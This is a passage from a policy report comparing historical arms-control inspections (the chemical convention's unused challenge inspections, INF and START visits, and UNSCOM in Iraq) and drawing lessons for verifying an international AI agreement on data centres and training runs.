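The long disuse of challenge inspections is probably now one reason states do not request them. Tucker argues that each year without an inspection makes the first one more politically charged and raises the amount of proof people will expect. By 2002 the workshop's participants already thought it was too late to present challenge inspections as a normal part of the system. They expected the first one to attract many reporters and raise unrealistic hopes that it would expose a clear violation. In January of that year John Bolton, then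 the senior American arms-control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that some governments were wrong to treat a request as an abuse of power, but the United States still made no request.

A disagreement over Article IX adds to the stigma. India and other developing countries regard a challenge inspection as a last resort, after consultations have failed. India compared it to entering someone else's house and asked how that could ever be routine. Western governments reply that the text only says states "should" consult first, and Asada agrees with their legal reading. Greengarden notes that an earlier draft said "shall". Whatever the law requires, the 2002 experts thought that many countries would take a demand without prior consultation as an insult, while consulting first could give a violator time to clean up.

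Stigma cannot explain why no state used challenge inspection in the first few years, when there was no long record of disuse. It is better understood as strengthening the other reasons.

The remaining explanation is that the provision may work by deterring cheating, which would leave states with little reason to use it. Some of the record is consistent with this, since members had destroyed more than 98% of the world's declared stockpiles by 2021. But routine inspectors watched that destruction, and most members never had chemical weapons, so it is hard to give challenge inspections much of the credit.

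Syria is strong evidence against relying on an unused threat. Its government used chlorine and sarin after joining the convention, and Masterson suggests that the lack of precedent may have encouraged it to think it could keep weapons at little risk. Britain had argued years earlier that the threat deters more when governments see inspections happen fairly often. Still, it is possible that a more cautious government, with no great power behind it, has given up a program for fear of inspectors, since such a decision would leave no public trace.

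No single explanation covers every case. With Iran, governments most likely held back because they feared that an inspection would find nothing or provoke retaliation, and also because they wanted to protect their sources. For the attacks, governments had other ways to collect evidence and little hope that searching the suspect's territory would change what happened next.

### What this predicts for AI

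A hidden training run resembles the Iranian case much more than the Syrian one. It leaves no patients to examine and no contaminated soil in another country. Most of the alternatives that governments preferred after chemical attacks would be unavailable, which is a reason to expect more demands for access. Governments might also make the accusation without requesting an inspection, as the United States did with Iran.

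The need to protect sources would matter less for a hidden building than for a hidden use of a declared one. A government could show commercial satellite images of the 10-megawatt building with the cooling towers and reveal almost nothing about its intelligence sources. Evidence of a forbidden run inside a declared data center would more likely come from an employee or an intercepted message, so the government would have more reason to keep quiet.

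An accuser would fear a clean result less under a ban on undeclared clusters, where inspectors can settle the matter by counting chips, than under a limit on training runs, where they need records. An accuser who expected inspectors to find no usable records would be tempted not to request an inspection.

Retaliation is the most serious obstacle to challenge inspections of AI facilities, because the likeliest suspects are the states with the most AI chips, chiefly the United States and China. Each has data centers full of commercial and military secrets, and either could respond to a demand for an inspection by making its own within hours. Neither would need a powerful ally to protect it, since both hold Security Council vetoes. Smaller members could make the demand instead, but many of them would depend on one of the two for chips or computing power. The chemical convention gives little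 reason for optimism, since no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection of a site in a great power.

The stigma around challenge inspections would probably grow as it did under the chemical convention, so the first two or three years of an AI agreement would be important. If deterrence depends on governments believing that an inspection could happen, an unused provision would deter the strongest states least.

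### Remedies

The 2002 experts called the first inspection "long overdue" and thought one or two a year would be healthy. Several wanted a lower threshold for requests. They also warned that a request without a real basis could do as much damage as no requests at all, which makes it difficult to choose the first case. Asada suggests that a state first ask for an inspection in an allied country over some technical question, to get everyone used to the procedure. But this would not show whether a state will risk demanding entry to a rival's site.

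Money is a smaller problem that members could solve easily. The OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections in 2002, so sending the scenario's 30 inspectors would have meant fewer routine visits to chemical plants. The experts proposed a contingency fund.

The most popular remedy has been practice inspections, which Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held by 2002. These taught useful lessons. In Brazil, for example, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. But the teams had only about ten people, and both sides had agreed to take part. Practice improves how an inspection is carried out once a state has decided to demand one, but it doesn't address the decision itself.

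A more promising approach is to allow inspections without an accusation of a breach. Britain proposed this in 1989, with "ad hoc" inspections that any member could request at any site. Developing countries rejected the plan because they thought it was too close to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. South Africa revived the idea in 2000. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, adopted a similar measure in 1997 that lets its inspectors ask for access to clear up an inconsistency in a state's information. Automatic triggers would also avoid an accusation, by starting an inspection when agreed measurements failed to match, without anyone having to request it.

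Asada doubts that the chemical convention could now add such visits, because its members already receive routine inspections and would want something in return for accepting more. An AI agreement could include these visits from the start, as part of the bargain that gives members access to chips or to each other's markets.

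## Short-notice inspections that states did use: missiles and conventional forces

American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases at short notice in 1988, four years before negotiators finished the chemical convention. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, gave each side a yearly allowance of visits that it could use without accusing the other of anything. Agreements on long-range missiles and on armies in Europe followed. Rivals can evidently get used to admitting each other's inspectors, but most of these visits were to sites the host had already listed.

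### Washington withdraws its own demand

On 12 March 1987, American negotiators proposed short-notice inspections of suspect sites as well as declared ones, with no right of refusal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, an official accepted that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters, but expected them not to because the Americans would then demand to see the KGB's.

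Accounts differ on how far Moscow accepted the American proposal for inspections at "any time and place." The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, reports that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting it and were willing to go further. *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), a staff paper from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reports that the Soviet draft treaty of April 1987 left out suspect sites. It adds that Soviet negotiators then asked for access to American bases in third countries anywhere in the world, and claimed in public that their own plan was more intrusive. On this evidence, Moscow had accepted the principle by that summer but not the American text.

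Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American inspection proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. Some hard-liners had favored the proposal as a way to make Moscow reject the treaty. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed very strict inspections of missile sites and factories, and American negotiators soon limited their own demand to a few facilities.

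The administration explained that verification had become easier because there would be no legal missiles left to confuse with illegal ones. The March plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles, but in July the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate the missiles altogether. Staples also gives this reason but adds that officials weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive or privately owned American ones. The concern about American sites probably mattered more, because a total ban makes any missile that inspectors find proof of a breach but does not make a hidden one easier to find. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*, the finished treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no missile hidden somewhere on their territory.

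### An INF inspection from notice to departure

The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces the inspection protocol, which sets out the procedure. At least 16 hours before landing, the inspecting state had to tell the host the point of entry, the arrival time, the inspectors' names and when they would name the site, but not the site itself. The team of up to ten people then named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing.

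Within one hour of the time set for naming the site, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and their support equipment from leaving it. The host had to get the inspectors there within nine hours. Briefings could take one more hour, after which the team had 24 hours to inspect, or up to 32 if the host agreed.

The host therefore had at least 20 hours' warning that inspectors would visit some site, but no more than ten hours between learning which one and letting them in. The chemical convention allows 120 hours at an undeclared site. Naming the site late also made cheating take more work. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones, and a government hiding missiles at several of them would have had to clear every site it was using each time an inspection team was due.

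Until the inspectors arrived, the host alone enforced the freeze. That was tolerable for missiles, since a large launcher leaving a known base might well show up on a satellite image. Once on site, inspectors could patrol the perimeter, stand at the exits and search any vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. The two governments had agreed on the perimeter when they listed the site, so nobody had to negotiate it.

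A minimum size for searches also protected the host's secrets. Inspectors could look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold a missile, a missile stage, a launcher or support equipment. They also had to ask their escorts to take photographs for them.

Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. It did not have to explain its choices to the other side.

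Short visits could count missiles, but the treaty needed a different method where a permitted missile resembled a banned one. The first stage of the Soviet SS-25, which remained legal, looked very much like that of the banned SS-20, so telling legal production from illegal production required inspectors at the factory gate every day. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. For up to three years, each side could also ask the other, six times a year, to open the garage roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles and display the missiles to satellites. The host had six hours to comply.

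### The record of use and the disputes

The first round of INF inspections was the most intense. An American inspection agency official recalled in the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s* that his teams had 60 days in the summer of 1988 to visit all 133 Soviet facilities and check the declared numbers. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

Some disputes were petty. The Soviets billed the Americans for parking and guarding their inspection aircraft, although the Americans had not charged for the same service. The next treaty required the host to pay these costs.

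A much more serious dispute ended the treaty, and inspectors played no part in settling it. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing a new Russian missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet*. The right to inspect had ended 18 years earlier. Even if it had still been in force, it would have covered only current and former sites on the agreed lists.

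In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure of verification under the INF Treaty or the later treaties on long-range missiles. That is a good record, although it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

### START I and its list of suspect sites

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, allowed "suspect-site inspections", but these were narrower than their name suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors could visit only facilities on an agreed list, to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages there. These visits counted toward the same limit of 15 a year as ordinary checks of declared data, with at most two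 a year at any one facility.

The shared allowance let a government inspect a plant it suspected as part of a program of visits already under way. It also gave the government a reason not to use visits on weak suspicions, since each one left one fewer for checking declared bases.

Both governments had strong reasons to insist on a list. It kept inspectors away from unrelated secrets, whose exposure had been the main American worry in 1987, and it made a fast timetable practical. Under START I, each site had a map with fixed boundaries and an assigned point of entry, and a government had to choose points of entry close enough to its sites to meet the travel limits. Governments cannot make these preparations for a building that one side does not admit exists.

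START I offered only a special access visit for sites off the list. A party with an urgent concern could propose one through the treaty's joint commission, but the other party could decline and suggest another way to settle the matter. The two governments therefore had an agreed way to discuss a suspicion but no right to enter each other's unlisted sites.

### Inspecting an area instead of a building

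The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Most inspections under it were of declared sites. A challenge inspection covered a specified area of up to 65 square kilometers outside those sites, and the number a state had to accept was less than a quarter of its quota for declared sites.

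The host could also refuse, but it still had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no limited weapons (Greco 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). If it let inspectors in, it could keep them out of "sensitive points", covered objects, and containers measuring less than two meters in any dimension, but its escorts had to declare whether any limited weapons were inside.

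The treaty's inspections did not cover weapons factories. The United States wanted to monitor production, but France and Britain objected that this would open their own factories to inspection while those in North America and east of the Urals stayed closed. An inspection proposal can thus fail for lack of reciprocity when it would expose one side's facilities more than the other's.

The Vienna Document, also of 1990, is a politically binding agreement on military openness among European and North American states. It was stricter about refusal, since a state had to accept up to three inspections of specified areas a year and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of a request. European governments have used these inspections regularly. This is the most encouraging precedent for undeclared sites, because inspectors could go to an area that nobody had put on a list. But they were looking for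 troops and heavy equipment, and the host could keep them away from sensitive points, which could include the building they wanted to see.

### Why governments used them

Part of the contrast with the Chemical Weapons Convention comes from comparing different kinds of visit. Visits to listed missile bases resemble the convention's routine inspections, which are also frequent. The convention's unused challenge inspection more closely resembles the suspect-site visits that the United States gave up in 1987 and the special access visits that either side could decline under START I.

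The design of the missile treaties still made a difference, and the quota was probably the most important part of it. A government allowed 20 visits a year can inspect its rival without first deciding to confront it. Its officials plan visits, train teams and expect visits in return. The quota also makes retaliation much weaker, because an angry government can only use visits it was already entitled to make.

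Reciprocity worked well for two countries with similar weapons and secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms-control treaties and found that bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases. These inspectors report to their own government, which can act on their findings without persuading an international council.

These inspections were also easier because missiles are large and inspectors can compare the number they see with the number the host has declared. Inspectors needed tape measures and scales more than knowledge of how the weapons worked. Finding no violation was also less embarrassing than it would be after an accusation about chemical weapons, because nobody had predicted a violation.

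Better relations between Washington and Moscow surely made all of this easier. But they don't fully explain it, because the same two governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention during the same period of better relations and never requested a challenge inspection under it.

### The same conditions between the United States and China

Quotas would transfer to data centers most easily. Each government could pick a fixed number of the other's declared sites a year and name them only after its inspectors had landed. But equal numbers might be unfair. In the INF Treaty's first years, 20 visits could reach about 15% of the original Soviet sites but 59% of the American ones. If one country declared far more data centers than the other, a quota set as a share of each side's sites would work better. If only a handful of sites were large enough to matter, the host could prepare them all,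 so naming sites late would achieve less than it did with missiles.

Whether reciprocity would help is more doubtful. With similar secrets at stake, each country would have a reason to treat the other's inspectors properly. But the events of 1987 suggest that governments also offer less access when they must accept the same inspections themselves, and American companies would be at least as unhappy about Chinese inspectors as the missile makers were about Soviet ones. Baker argues that governments have accepted comparable intrusions before, since the superpowers disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This precedent is persuasive for disclosing where AI facilities are but less so for revealing what is inside them, and Baker accepts that AI inspections would need new methods that protect the chip users' data.

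Data centers abroad would further complicate a bilateral deal. The INF Treaty required separate agreements with the European countries where the missiles were based, and inspecting an American company's data center in a third country would presumably require similar agreements.

Inspectors could count large numbers of AI chips, so they could check an inventory much as they checked a missile base. But the rules that protected secrets by size would not work, because a standard server rack is about 60 centimeters wide and a host applying the European treaty's two-meter rule could keep every rack closed. The freeze on movements would also have to be rewritten to cover files as well as trucks, and for up to nine hours only the host would be enforcing it.

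A government could inspect declared data centers without implying an accusation, but naming a particular unlisted building would reveal its suspicion, whatever the agreement calls the visit. A small quota of area inspections, modeled on the Vienna Document, might make suspicion less obvious if each side used its full allowance every year and sometimes chose areas where it suspected nothing. The two governments would have to give up the right to keep inspectors out of sensitive points large enough to hold a cluster, a concession that European states did not make even for tanks.

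Baker points out that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. Washington and Beijing could likewise begin with a few visits a year to declared data centers that do less sensitive work, then add undeclared areas once both had some practice hosting inspections.

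## Iraq in the 1990s: inspections without notice against organized concealment

Between 1991 and 1998, United Nations inspectors could enter any site in Iraq without notice, and the government had no right to turn them away. Washington and Moscow had refused to give each other such powers. Iraq obstructed the inspectors throughout, but they still uncovered its nuclear weapons program within months and later built a strong case that it had made biological weapons. They never established how much it had kept.

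### Rights imposed after a war

Iraq accepted these inspections because it had lost a war. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), passed on 3 April, made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq agreeing to give up its chemical and biological weapons, anything usable for nuclear weapons, and missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would lead the nuclear inspections. The embargo on Iraqi exports would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

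The resolution did not say what inspectors could do once they reached a site. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, writes that UN officials drafted the detailed rules and that Iraq rejected them until 14 May, when it accepted them under an implied threat of force. The rules let inspectors arrive unannounced, take documents, interview staff, collect samples and fly over the country. In August, after the first confrontations, *Security Council resolution 707* (1991) demanded immediate and unrestricted access to all sites and records. It also ordered Iraq to stop hiding, moving or destroying material, as Britain's official Iraq Inquiry notes.

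Governments did not have to request these inspections. They passed tips to UNSCOM, which chose the sites, so they could act on a suspicion without publicly accusing Iraq. Iraq also could not retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. Reluctance to accuse another state publicly and fear of retaliation are two likely reasons why states have not used the chemical convention's challenge inspections, and neither applied here. Governments still worried about exposing their sources. Tucker reports that UNSCOM's leaders and chief inspectors could look at American satellite photographs, but its staff could not keep them.

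### The trucks at Falluja

The IAEA's first team arrived in mid-May 1991 at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and found bombed buildings with no equipment and almost no files. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports signs that Iraqis had further damaged some buildings after the bombing and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide traces of their work.

Iraq had more trouble hiding the power supply. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) describes one building at Tuwaitha with a 7.4-megawatt supply, far more than its stated purpose required. Iraqi workers had leveled the building by the time the second team visited in June. At a nearby workshop, they had emptied two undamaged buildings and torn out parts of the concrete floor, but left behind a strongly magnetized crane. At Tarmiya, a building that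 supposedly made transformers had a supply of more than 100 megawatts and its own source of cooled, purified water.

Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. On 23 June the second team tried to follow the magnets into an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, but guards turned the inspectors away that day and again on 25 June. The United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections* records that the equipment was gone when the inspectors got in on 26 June.

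American satellites tracked the trucks to a military transport base at Falluja, and UNSCOM's headquarters sent the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived at the gate without warning on 28 June. While guards argued with them, two members of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others followed it by car onto a motorway, where they found nearly 100 heavy vehicles. The drivers had left in such a hurry that some of the equipment was uncovered and several trucks had stalled. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors still took photographs.

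Iraq provides the best evidence for short notice of any case so far. In no more than three days, Iraq cleared Abu Ghraib of magnets up to 4.5 meters across, and the Chemical Weapons Convention would have allowed it five days. At Falluja, though, the inspectors needed both surprise and someone to tell them where the trucks had gone.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) reproduces an UNSCOM briefing on how Baghdad responded to the photographs. On 30 June the government formed a committee under Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, to decide what to do with the weapons and material it had hidden. On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium. UNSCOM believed that the committee also ordered other banned weapons to be secretly destroyed that month. Iraq did not admit this destruction until March 1992.

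### Four days in a parking lot

The magnets proved that Iraq had been enriching uranium but not that it was designing a bomb. In September 1991, acting on intelligence, another IAEA team entered two buildings in central Baghdad that housed the headquarters of the weapons program, called Petrochemical 3. The team found files that Iraq had failed to remove.

Iraqi officials took back some of the papers, and the inspectors refused to surrender a second set, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Soldiers then held the team in the parking lot from 24 to 28 September while television broadcast the standoff around the world. The inspectors left with the documents. One was a progress report on an implosion bomb, covering its neutron source, its firing system and the calculations behind it. Payrolls and organization charts showed how many people worked on the program. On 14 October Iraq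 acknowledged research on nuclear weapons.

In July 1998 an inspector made a similar find at air force headquarters, a record of the chemical bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and kept it. Figures the team had noted suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it claimed, which left that many more to account for. By then the Security Council was divided and, according to the Washington Institute, had not declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations since 1993.

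### How Iraq organized the hiding

The inspectors learned how concealment worked mainly because Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan in August 1995 after a family quarrel. Iraq then led UNSCOM to a chicken farm that Kamel supposedly owned, handed over 150 boxes of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. The farm's manager said that the Special Security Organization, one of the agencies protecting the president, had seized the farm about ten days earlier. The Iraq Inquiry notes that aerial images showed several shipping containers had left shortly before the inspectors came.

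One of the documents contained April 1991 instructions to Al Atheer, a site for designing and making nuclear weapons. The staff were to remove evidence, hide documents, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections. UNSCOM's final account, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), says inspectors had met these same practices throughout their work.

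By that account, a small committee under the president's secretary made the main decisions. The Special Security Organization watched the inspectors and helped run a unit that moved and guarded hidden items. The elite Special Republican Guard supplied trucks and men, and the intelligence service handled secret purchases abroad. Convoys under Special Security's control could pass checkpoints without papers, so they left no records for inspectors to find.

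The hiding places could be ordinary. In July 1991 a guard officer, Major Izzadin al-Majid, received tools and parts for making Scud missile engines and kept them at his villa in a Baghdad suburb until the following March. Iraq said the tools and parts came from about ten truckloads that it had taken to a dry riverbed to blow up. UNSCOM found that more than 100 vehicles had gathered there that July, and it never learned what most of them carried.

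### How much warning Iraq got

Although the inspections were formally without notice, inspectors needed helicopters to reach sites far from Baghdad, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice of those flights so that it could stand down its air defenses. The inspectors would reserve a large block of airspace to disguise their destination, but Iraq could still tell from the block which of its secret sites might be at risk.

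Iraqi agents also bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones and listened to UN radio traffic. When UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, met Kamel in Jordan, Kamel recognized Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had placed in UNSCOM. Tucker says the UN agencies were slow to face the problem, partly because the United Nations was used to sharing information freely. The agencies eventually set up secure rooms and gave inspectors radio call signs in place of names. Even so, UNSCOM conceded in 1999 that Iraq had apparently predicted when, and in some cases where, inspections would happen.

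UNSCOM also considered reducing travel time by adding two bases, in Mosul and Basra, which would have let its teams reach nearly every listed site within two hours. This would have reduced delays on the road, but an informer in the office could still have given the sites advance warning.

### Inspecting the concealment itself

UNSCOM partly overcame this concealment by using evidence that Iraq did not control. From August 1991 an American U-2 aircraft took photographs for it, and during surprise inspections its own helicopters hovered over the perimeter to spot anything leaving. It also asked foreign suppliers what they had sold. They reported that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, of which UNSCOM could find only 22. Iraq replied that the rest had gone to regional clinics that later burned down. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year,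 and the nutrients had come in drums of 25 kilograms or more, although they would spoil soon after a drum was opened. Without directly observing any weapons work, UNSCOM had gathered strong circumstantial evidence of a biological weapons program.

After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM also began to investigate the concealment system directly. From the spring of 1996 it interviewed people who had taken part in the concealment and inspected sites belonging to the security agencies. While Iraqi guards held teams at the gate, the U-2 photographed movements elsewhere. In June 1996 it recorded vehicles moving at security sites beside presidential areas, and in the summer of 1997 convoys again moved in response to inspections.

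The method's results were ambiguous. The photographs showed that Iraq reacted to inspectors, but they did not show what was in the trucks. The agencies that UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Saddam, and they might have moved people, files or equipment to protect him from a coup or American bombing. Inspectors regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers purged, which could likewise have been done to hide weapons or to protect Saddam.

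### Ministries, bases and palaces

Inspecting the security agencies led to much harder disputes over access. In March 1996 Iraq kept a team out of the Irrigation Ministry in Baghdad for 18 hours. When the inspectors got in, they found an incinerator burning, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that any incriminating papers had probably been destroyed by then. In June Iraq declared five guard bases off-limits and aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters.

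Ekeus and Aziz settled that dispute on 22 June. Iraq would open all sites, and UNSCOM would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns, in the words of the Washington Institute. Each side could interpret "legitimate" for itself, and the obstruction continued. In September 1997 Iraq refused access to a security site inside a presidential area, and in January 1998 it stopped an inspection of the concealment system after one day.

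UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad in February 1998 to head off American air strikes. Iraq agreed again to unrestricted access, but senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors at eight presidential sites. Inspectors toured all eight that spring and found no banned weapons. The agreement got them into places that Iraq had kept closed, but it removed most of the surprise, since a party of diplomats is hard to assemble in secret. UNSCOM later complained that special rules for particular kinds of site had only led to more disputes, and questioned whether a credible monitoring system should have such rules at all.

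Iraq cut back its cooperation in August 1998, cut it further at the end of October, and promised on 14 November to resume it in full. A month later, the IAEA said that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed, but Annan described UNSCOM's report as a mixed picture, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. UNSCOM withdrew its staff, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December, and Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return.

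### The espionage charge

Iraq had called the inspectors spies from the start. In 1991 it called David Kay, who led the teams at Falluja and in the parking lot, a CIA agent. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Iraq said the same of two American team leaders that year. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Aziz later wrote that the large inspections begun in March 1997 were a cover for studying how Iraq protected its leaders.

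The accusation was partly true. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that for three years American intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN teams to listen to the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes this report alongside a statement by Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor, flatly denying any spying. Both could be right if UNSCOM didn't know Washington was using it.

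UNSCOM could hardly have avoided Iraq's suspicion. It borrowed its inspectors from governments and relied on those governments for intelligence. Once it began to study the concealment system, it also needed to know how Saddam's guards communicated and moved, the same information a government planning to kill him would want. This gave Iraq a good reason, among many bad ones, to close its security sites to inspectors.

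### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group could search the country without a government obstructing it. Its report, which Duelfer presented in October 2004, concluded that Iraq's capability to produce weapons of mass destruction had been "essentially destroyed in 1991" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004). RFE/RL reported that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons when the invasion began and was not rebuilding its nuclear program, although Duelfer could not entirely rule out that a few weapons from before 1991 remained.

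The secret destruction of July 1991 had therefore been largely real. Iraq had lied about its extent, kept some parts and documents, and hidden its biological program for four more years. But because Iraq destroyed the weapons without witnesses and said it had kept no records, it could not prove that they were gone. UNSCOM correctly said that it could not verify Iraq's account, and it never claimed to know that Iraq still had large stocks.

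Tucker reported in 1996 that surprise inspections had repeatedly found nothing since 1992, and attributed this partly to Iraqi spying. Iraq did spy, and some sites had clearly been cleaned, but a simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the weapons no longer existed.

Iraq kept obstructing inspections, the Iraq Survey Group concluded, because Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted to keep the ability to start again, and was confident he could outlast the inspectors without cooperating fully. He also disliked the intrusion and the loss of face, and did not want to show Iran how weak Iraq had become. By the Group's account, Iraq was by then mostly hiding knowledge, held by its scientists and in its papers. Its obstruction in the late 1990s was therefore good evidence that it had something to hide, but not that it still had stockpiles.

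The findings suggest that the inspections were more effective than they appeared in 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reports that the inspections helped persuade Saddam to get rid of his weapons. The timing is consistent with this, since Aziz's committee met two days after the chase at Falluja.

### Applying this to a data center

An AI agreement between willing parties would not give inspectors anything like these rights. Iraq accepted them after a military defeat and under an embargo, and still resisted. The case is useful mainly for showing which kinds of evidence survived that resistance.

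Bulky equipment was the hardest evidence to hide. The suspected building with 10,000 H100s would contain about 1,250 servers, and removing them would take a convoy that satellites or aircraft might follow, as they followed the magnets. The comparison is limited because the U-2 flew over a defeated country, and neither the United States nor China would allow the other such flights. Satellites can also miss a site. Before the war, Western analysts overlooked Tarmiya, which had no security fence and drew its power through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. A government could hide a data center the same way.

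Papers and computer files survived only when someone made a mistake. Eighteen hours was probably enough to burn whatever papers the Irrigation Ministry held, and deleting files is quicker. UNSCOM learned a good deal from Iraqi computers and asked for more specialists to examine them, but it often found that the computers at the sites Iraq cared about most had already been purged. An inspection team looking for AI training records would need to arrive before anyone in the building knew it was coming. It would have to guard its plans against a hostile intelligence service and tell very few people the destination in advance.

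Iraq could not destroy records held in other countries. Inspectors caught it through its purchases of bacterial nutrients because foreign companies had kept their invoices, and sales records for AI chips could serve the same purpose if sellers had to keep them. Iraq also could not easily stop people from revealing what they knew. In September 2002 the Pentagon asked former UNSCOM inspectors how to find Iraq's weapons, and they recommended an investigation that drew on help from Iraqis, according to a declassified CIA account. War planners instead sent a unit from one suspected site to the next.

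## North Korea in 1993: a special inspection refused

In Iraq, the IAEA's inspectors could rely on Security Council orders, but in most countries they have only a safeguards agreement, under which a state lets the agency check that its nuclear material is not going into weapons. These agreements include a right to make "special inspections", which can cover places the state never declared. In February 1993 the IAEA used this right for the first time to demand entry to undeclared sites, in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

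### What the standard agreement allows

Under paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency may make a special inspection if it decides that the information it has about a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for it to do its job. It may also make one to check a special report, which a state must send if, for example, it believes nuclear material has gone missing.

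Paragraph 77 requires the agency and the state to consult first. The agency can then visit additional places, but only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration or to the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors. When the Board considers the matter "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without delay. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, the Board may report the state to the UN Security Council.

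As with UNSCOM, a government that suspects another can pass on its evidence and let the agency demand the inspection. But the suspected state gets plenty of warning. It learns during the consultations which place the agency wants to see, and the agreement sets no deadline for allowing access. Routine inspectors, by contrast, can visit a plutonium plant on 24 hours' notice.

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

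North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its initial report, a list of its nuclear material and installations. The list included the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor.

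Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste. The mix of isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. From July 1992 the IAEA found that they did not. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs, which meant that two more gloves must exist somewhere. Inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

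The missing waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, Blix said, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste.

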